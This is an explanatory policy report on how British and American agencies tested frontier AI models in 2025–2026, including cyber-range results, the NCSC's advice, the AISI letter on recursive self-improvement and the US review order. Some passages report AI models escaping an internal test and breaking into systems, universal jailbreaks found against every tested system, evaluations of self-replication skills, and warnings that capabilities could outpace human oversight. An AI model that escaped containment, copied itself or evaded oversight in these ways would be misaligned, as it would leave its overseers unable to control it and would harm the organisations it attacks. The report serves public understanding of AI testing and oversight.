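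Another argument against relying on legislation is that legal powers achieve little without people who can use them. Regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation as well as legal authority. Narayan gave a historical example in his October speech. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills and factories had failed because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. The comparison is only partial, because AISI has experts but, unlike the inspectors, no law to enforce.

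AISI might also lose some of the help it gets now if the law compelled companies to cooperate. A statute would have to define everything that AISI's testers now get by asking, including conversations with engineers, and a resentful company could supply only what the statute listed. This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law, but it assumes that companies would stop offering anything beyond what the law required. A company could still want to help because it valued AISI's advice on its safeguards.

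Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His immediate plan was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in preparation, to cover serious AI incidents. The changes would cover identifying and reporting incidents and near misses and allow for proper reviews afterwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A duty to report failures would give the government information it now has to ask for, but would not let AISI test a model before a failure happened.

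### What a British law could require of an American company

Parliament can make laws that apply to foreign companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers websites based abroad if they have a significant number of British users, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A law on frontier AI could similarly make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. Some developers also have staff and assets within reach of a British court. Google DeepMind, for example, is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American.

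Such a law would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, however, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and a condition on British sales would not have applied. Parliament could write a broader law covering models that nobody offers in Britain, but a court would then have to penalise a foreign company for withholding a model it did not sell there.

The law would have more force over a model such as Claude Opus 5.5, which its developer wants to sell widely. The developer could give AISI access and launch as planned, postpone the British launch, or leave British customers with an older model. It would weigh the cost of testing against the revenue it expected from a fairly small market. If it refused access, British businesses and public services would also be worse off.

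Apple's dispute with the Home Office shows that Britain can have a legal power over an American company and still have to negotiate with Washington. Early in 2025, the Home Office reportedly used its surveillance powers to order Apple to provide access to encrypted customer data. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from new British users instead of building a way in, and in August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Encrypted personal data and unreleased AI models raise different questions, however, and developers have volunteered to let AISI test their models.

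An American ban would be harder still to overcome. In September the White House only made a request, and a British legal duty might have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to decline it. If the US government forbade them to share a model abroad, they could not obey both countries, and they would almost certainly obey the US, where they are based. The US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier in 2026. A British statute would therefore help most against a reluctant developer whose own government did not object to the test.

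Some peers would rather Britain depended less on American companies. In a House of Lords debate in June, one argued that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, could lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Such a model might keep public services running if American firms withdrew theirs. AISI would still need access to the American models to find out what criminals could do with them.

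### Best practice without a mandate

AISI has also tried to influence developers by publishing a paper on how companies should manage the risks of building frontier models, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It was published on the day of Narayan's speech and followed Burnham's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for secure, suitably transparent development. AISI says in the paper that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to identify the most urgently needed technical practices and controls and develop them with industry and others.

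The institute looks beyond finished models because some risks now appear during development. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test, so a check shortly before a public launch could have come too late. To prevent such an escape, a developer needs good controls on its own training and testing, whether or not an outside evaluator examines the model.

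AISI hopes that agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards, which a government could then write into its contracts or laws. The Seoul safety frameworks have already influenced legislation in this way, but they also show the method's weakness, since some companies published theirs late or not at all and others wrote in vague terms. AISI can avoid the vagueness by writing practices precise enough to test, but it can't make a company adopt them.

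A tester also cannot confirm through an external interface that a company follows such practices internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. The evaluators should examine at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, how it limits what those agents may do, and how well its models are aligned, and they should publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The heads of several frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. AISI has relevant experience, but the commitment does not oblige companies to choose it as the evaluator.

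Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of private AI testers that uses Inspect as its common software, and set the requirements for firms that test AI used in essential national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies the competence of testing bodies, could then approve the firms that met them. AISI could do much of this without access to unreleased American models, though ministers would have to widen its remit beyond security research. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, who also run the pre-deployment tests.

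## How British ministers, security agencies and financial authorities act on test results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make anyone act on its findings, so their effect depends on how others respond. Ministers can spend money and propose laws. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the country defend its computers, can advise organisations on what to repair, and financial regulators can require banks to make the repairs. Between December 2025 and December 2026, AISI gave officials a survey of two years of testing, two sets of cyber results and a letter to the prime minister. Ministers and the NCSC mostly responded by pressing existing advice and plans more urgently.

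### The Trends Report of December 2025

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. In cybersecurity, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model first completed an expert-level task, which can require ten years of experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. The success rate on hour-long software engineering tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% in two years.

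The biology results need more careful reading. Models outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. The report also included the 4.7-fold increase in non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20 out of 100 people using only the internet had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 out of 100 with a model, or 2.7 times as many. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. But the trial of 153 people found no significant effect on multistage work, so novices who succeed at single tasks may still be unable to complete a whole project.

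AISI also tested the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI thought models would probably still fail outside the laboratory, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

Safeguards had improved too. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safety rules on almost any subject. They found one for every system they tested, but the time needed rose from minutes on one generation of models to several hours on the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. That time depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defending the system. Safeguards improved less on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter.

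AISI promised in its factsheet that the government would use the report to inform policy and guide its dealings with developers. The government was more cautious in its press release the same day, which said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" and was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks.

The factsheet also listed the government's responses to advancing capabilities, all of them existing work, such as AISI's testing, research on keeping AI under control and regulation at the point of use. A supporter of legislation could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same report, since AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The results could not settle that argument, but they gave officials a baseline for judging whether a new model was unusual, which they needed within four months.

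### Mythos Preview and the warning to business

By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of how long the length of cyber tasks AI can complete takes to double from eight months to 4.7, counting from late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and about 5.9-fold at the newer one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April.

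AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version later succeeded in six of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to show that it was better. In May, AISI said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both clearly exceeded the February trend, but it could not yet tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

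AISI published the limits of the April test with the results. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around equipment that runs industrial plants. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI gave the model 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving when the tokens ran out. AISI noted in later work that the ranges of the time also had no defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

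On 15 April, a few days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to British business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that new models were becoming able to do "work that previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in software. According to Quinn's report for the technology site Digit, they cited AISI's testing to support the claim that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

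The ministers' claim was less precise than AISI's measurement. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, so the ministers either rounded generously or had a newer figure. AISI had also measured only the length of the tasks that models can complete, which is narrower than "capabilities". The number of attacks on British companies and the damage they do will not necessarily double at the same rate.

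The ministers asked companies to adopt official guidance and use the NCSC's services. At about the same time, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, urged organisations in a letter to the Financial Times to raise their basic security standards, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). None of this required a new policy, and many companies had not followed the same guidance when they could have done so a year earlier.

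It is harder to say whether the ministers would have written without AISI's test. Anthropic's announcement might have been enough, but a company's claim that its new model is dangerously good can also serve as advertising. AISI had run its own test and found the model substantially better at cyber attacks than any it had examined before. The result therefore probably let ministers issue the warning more confidently, but had less effect on whether they issued one.

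In the following weeks, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with DSIT, began exploring how to use frontier models to defend the government's own systems. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published on 12 June, cites AISI's evaluations of Mythos and GPT-5.5 as evidence of rapid progress, but adds that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. The government already had a plan to use new technology in its cyber defences, and the spring results gave it particular models to try and a reason to move faster.

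### Banks and their supervisors

The April letter asked banks, like other businesses, to improve their defences, but financial supervisors can require banks to do so. The Bank of England oversees the largest financial firms through its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees the conduct of the whole industry. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks and insurers must identify services, such as payments, whose failure would do intolerable harm, and set the longest interruption that customers and markets could bear. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within those limits during any severe but plausible disruption.

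A cyber range result can affect which attack scenarios count as plausible. Suppose a bank has planned for one attack a year by a highly skilled gang, because few gangs have the skill. If a model can do most of the skilled work, the bank's supervisor can reasonably ask what would happen if three gangs attacked in the same month. The supervisor can ask this, and require the bank to spend more on preparing for such attacks, without a new law.

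The financial authorities have also had their own test, CBEST, since 2014. Specialists use intelligence about current threats to choose a real attacker, then imitate that attacker against a bank's live systems. AISI's findings can inform that choice. Unlike a test on a simulated company, CBEST can show whether an attack would succeed against a particular bank while its own staff are watching the network. Each bank's results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far Mythos Preview changed any bank's supervision, though banks already had a duty to withstand attacks made with any tools.

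### Zero Energy

Once models could complete The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months developing a range called Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it followed much of the security advice that real companies receive. AISI told each model to take control of the research part of the network and gave it no hints or internet access.

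On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved the range.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A fault in the computing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used the fastest run, in which GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. Its typical run took almost three times as long. The cost covers only the use of the model, not the work of the people who set up the test. Twelve successes out of twelve are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time.

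AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, also says that the Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but they were still too low, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. Ministers who plan around AISI's forecasts should therefore allow for models gaining capabilities earlier than predicted.

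AISI attached a long list of caveats:

- It tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasises. Public versions have them switched on.
- Automated software protected the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- The computers lacked security updates from September onwards, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work properly in the simulation.
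- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which makes it unlike most companies' networks.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. The test therefore began roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside. It showed what the models could do from there, but not whether they could get in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, points out that readers easily miss this distinction. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from both positions.

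The misconfigured router makes the result less clean but not much less worrying, because real companies misconfigure their routers too. AISI did not notice the mistake, and apparently neither did the NCSC. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the target.

AISI also regards the results, like those of other capability tests, as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, an important omission for policy because most attackers today are people using tools.

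*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI examined a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model soon afterwards and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models, but OpenAI had already made the decision when the public saw AISI's evidence. By then, customers had been using GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with safeguards for nearly three months.

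### What the NCSC told organisations to do

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

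Help Net Security reports that Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. The test alone can't support that claim, which also depends on how well those companies defend themselves. The NCSC sees many of them, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His estimate is therefore partly the NCSC's judgement, which outsiders can't check as easily as a success rate.

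Haigh's forecast about open-weight models is less well supported. He said AISI's work suggested that these models trail the frontier by four to six months, so models as good at cyber attacks as Astra would probably be freely available during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so that lag would put them between January and March, and his forecast allows for a somewhat longer one. In July, AISI had found that the gap was narrower than the six to ten months of 2025. But it warned that it could not predict from this whether open-weight developers would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone the jump to Astra. If Haigh is right, the safeguards on OpenAI's public models will offer only brief protection, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

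The NCSC advised organisations to:

- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and keep track of the rest and who is responsible for them
- repair known weaknesses in exposed systems within hours instead of days
- watch continuously for intruders, and practise isolating and restoring systems
- replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can update or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside
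- protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and use passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to a device

Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new except the urgency. Some of it is also risky. A hospital that installs an update within hours has little time to check that the update won't disrupt its equipment, and may have to choose between that risk and the risk of delaying the update.

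The NCSC had been making much the same case for weeks. In its *State of the Cyber Nation* report of 3 November, it forecast that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. The agency also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

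Those attacks were less sophisticated than anything in Zero Energy. The NCSC found that the attackers used known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That is a good reason to disconnect old systems and install updates quickly, even without the additional support from Zero Energy.

One recommendation depended more directly on the tests. Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Companies often accept a security weakness because exploiting it would take rare skill and weeks of work. GPT-6.2 Astra did skilled work of this kind in a median of 15 hours for $168, and the model OpenAI had released in July could not do it. A company that accepted a risk in 2025 because few attackers were capable of exploiting it therefore has reason to reconsider.

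### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote about a different danger, recursive self-improvement, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. In recursive self-improvement, a model would build a better successor without human help, the successor would do the same, and progress might become very fast.

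The directors' central claim was that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read MPs their statement that they believed this but remained "highly uncertain", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors thought automated research could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, according to a detailed summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

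They relied heavily on figures from the companies. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI was substantially involved in over 90% of the company's research, though Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully automatic process for developing a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

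These numbers measure how much work the companies give to AI, but not how much that speeds up research, because agents can spend many hours on work that turns out to be useless. The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' own assessments. Shortages of computing power or training data could also slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

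An outside study from the same month is somewhat relevant here, though there is no sign that the letter relied on it. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, also sets out the objections that Anthropic had removed a great deal of data from the public version and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models were improving. AI may therefore account for only part of the faster progress.

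The letter also warns that, even without full automation, companies will have to use models to check other models' work if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check. A mistake that the checking models miss could then affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn about an important advance late.

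According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, AISI's directors also wrote that current safety tests have significant limits and that there is no reliable evidence they will suit much more capable systems. AISI had no test that could show when self-improvement would begin. Its letter drew on three years of evaluations, but the conclusion was expert judgement, so ministers had less to check than they would with cyber range results.

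Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He gave the MPs both the directors' conclusion and their qualification. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is less careful, because it includes his warning that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" but not the words "highly uncertain".

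### The letter, the attack and the Budget

By then Burnham also faced an emergency at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. On Friday 27 November, the department had announced disruption to some of its online services, which it later confirmed was caused by a cyberattack. Regular payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost data, although it was still investigating. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

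Some newspapers and websites reported Burnham's suggestion as fact. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* points out that the government had not identified the tools or published a completed forensic finding. Even if Burnham was right, the attack was poor evidence for the letter's main claim, because criminals can use AI to break into a government department whether or not AI models are helping to build their successors. The attack fits better with the NCSC's warnings about faster and cheaper crime.

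Burnham announced his responses to both on the same day, but their content and timing help distinguish what caused each.

| Measure announced on 30 November | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the attack and an expert-led review at the DWP | Attack | Both concern that incident |
| Rapid review of every department's cyber defences | Attack | It looks for similar weaknesses elsewhere |
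| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, promising a review of whether its rules should cover government services | Attack | The bill concentrated on essential services such as health, energy and water |
| AI Cabinet Committee, with Burnham in the chair | Letter, in part | Its remit covers AI's opportunities and safety, well beyond cyber defence |
| Call for four international "guardrails" | Letter, for the timing | Burnham had proposed a global role for AISI in September |
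| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Neither | The money was already in the Budget |

The letter is more likely to have changed the decision to create the AI Cabinet Committee than any other decision. A committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments, and AISI's warnings will carry more weight if the prime minister attends. But Burnham had been moving AI policy closer to himself since July, when AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. He also said he had spoken in the days before the announcement to AISI and the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The letter may have hastened the committee's creation or only given him a good occasion to announce it.

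Burnham's international proposals also had a longer history. In September he acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI when MPs questioned him, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He wants other countries to adopt the four guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" next year. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. AISI is to draft voluntary standards for companies. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

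The £500 million covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The announcement includes no separate figure for testing, so the full sum can't be counted as new money for AISI. The letter is unlikely to have prompted the spending, because it was dated a Sunday and by Monday the government was describing the money as part of a Budget it had already presented. The DWP attack, made public on the Friday, is almost as unlikely a cause. AISI's earlier results could well have helped to justify the spending, since the Mythos Preview tests were seven months old and ministers had been quoting AISI's figures to businesses since April.

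The same applies to the National Cyber Action Plan. On 30 November, the government said it would publish the plan on 9 December. Officials could have added a passage about the DWP or Zero Energy in those nine days, but they are unlikely to have started a national plan that late. The NCSC knew before AISI's announcement how hard Zero Energy was meant to be, because it had reviewed the design.

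## Government testing before release in the United States

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could compel them to submit models for testing more easily than the British government. So far it has relied on their consent. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with three more companies. In June President Donald Trump ordered a separate review for models with advanced hacking capabilities. He gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

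### Why an administration opposed to AI rules expanded testing

Trump had been removing AI rules since his first day back in office. In December 2025 he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company offered the model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

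About a month later, on 5 May, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's new agreements. The New York Times had reported the day before that the administration was considering an order on testing models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes this as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first.

The timing of the June order suggests that Mythos Preview contributed to it. So does the House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) explanation that the order was a response to models that can now find unknown software weaknesses, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. In April, British ministers had warned businesses about much the same abilities.

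But Mythos Preview can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI had already been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements dating from 2024. The Commerce Department said it had renegotiated these agreements to fit Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The alarm over Mythos explains the speed of the expansion and the June order's narrow focus on hacking better than it explains why the government tests models at all.

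Testing also conflicts less with the administration's promises than it seems to, because a voluntary test is not a rule. The government benefits too. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review's real purpose is to let officials know early what is coming, which could help them in both attack and defence.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

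Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May. Their agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. CAISI can test in classified settings and study versions of the models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testers can use secret information about real attackers only in a classified setting.

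CAISI draws some of that knowledge from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. The taskforce brings together specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. CAISI's own staff can measure how well a model answers questions about nuclear physics, for example, but people from the weapons laboratories know which answers would help somebody build a bomb.

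By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but that number does not show whether any result changed a model or delayed a launch. Two of the results it published concern Chinese models, DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Nextgov/FCW reports that CAISI found DeepSeek behind on accuracy, security and cost. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI needed no company's permission to test it and had no trade secrets to protect. CAISI also had a political reason to publish, since part of its job is to point out weaknesses in rival countries' AI.

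### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May and had invited leading AI executives, but he called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to slow innovation. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed the order twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

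The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with three steps:

1. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies measure its hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
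2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before a public launch. The order sets no timetable for any later public release, so a developer could spend a month on the government's review and several more weeks with its partners. The order also directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate, so that they can find their own weaknesses.

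The main change from the May draft was the length of the review, which the draft had allowed to last up to 90 days. BGR reports that some people in the industry had wanted only 14. Fourteen days would be enough for automated tests like those the British institute runs, but would leave little time to investigate a worrying result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than 90 days apart, so a 90-day review under the draft could have lasted until the next model was ready.

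The order covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers. CAISI would have to catch that danger through its agreements.

| | CAISI's agreements | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision-maker | CAISI and the developer | Director of the NSA |
| Dangers tested | Cyber, biological and chemical, among others | Cyber only |
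| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Can the developer decline? | Yes | Yes |

The order makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how officials may use the model. These rules matter because a dishonest employee or a careless agency could leak years of expensive work to a rival. But the order leaves the details to the agencies and developers, and creates no right that a company could enforce against the government. A developer that wants to be able to sue over a leak should put the terms in a separate contract.

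A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order, which also rules out using its review provisions to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the developer might still lose out on government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as a trusted partner.

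### How officials have carried it out

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework and arranged to meet companies the next day. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document or disclose what the tests would measure or when companies would start using the framework. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the subject had become more urgent by then because AI agents had broken into companies' systems a few weeks earlier.

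The public knows little, and most of it comes from companies and unnamed officials. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Politico report that Semafor cites, the review would cover only the most capable models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. That would keep the NSA's workload manageable but leave out Chinese open-weight models that criminals could download.

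At least one important model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has gone through the review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted the model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI had an interest in good relations with the reviewers, and Altman did not say what they had found. The administration has also tried to control who sees a model after its own testers. In September, it asked that new models be kept from the British institute.

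### CAISI under a new name

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other documents, except those set by statute. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the British institute used the new name in a post in October. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was retitled after it was published and was last modified on 30 September 2026.

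NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial systems. Its job has changed little since June 2025, although its new name suggests that it studies machines far more intelligent than people.

CAISSI's mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations", which leaves the NSA in charge of the secret benchmarks. CAISSI can still contribute to classified work, because its agreements allow it and its mandate includes developing test methods with the defence department and intelligence agencies. The June order also required the agencies designing the review to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISSI's parent agency.

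CAISI has few resources for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November. It has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left in April after four days, reportedly pushed out by officials. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run CAISI as well.

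The centre has stopped publishing its test reports too, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could let political aides soften findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would find it hard to tell if aides had softened the findings.

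### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part. Microsoft, which had made a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not take part.

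The accord relies on companies to check themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump described it as "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force.

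The companies set themselves dates when they met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
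- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

These promises could cover dangers that a test shortly before release would miss, such as the July escape from OpenAI's internal test. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House has not said what an auditor must examine, what counts as a failure or who will see the report. An auditor that finds a problem may be able to tell only the company that hired it.

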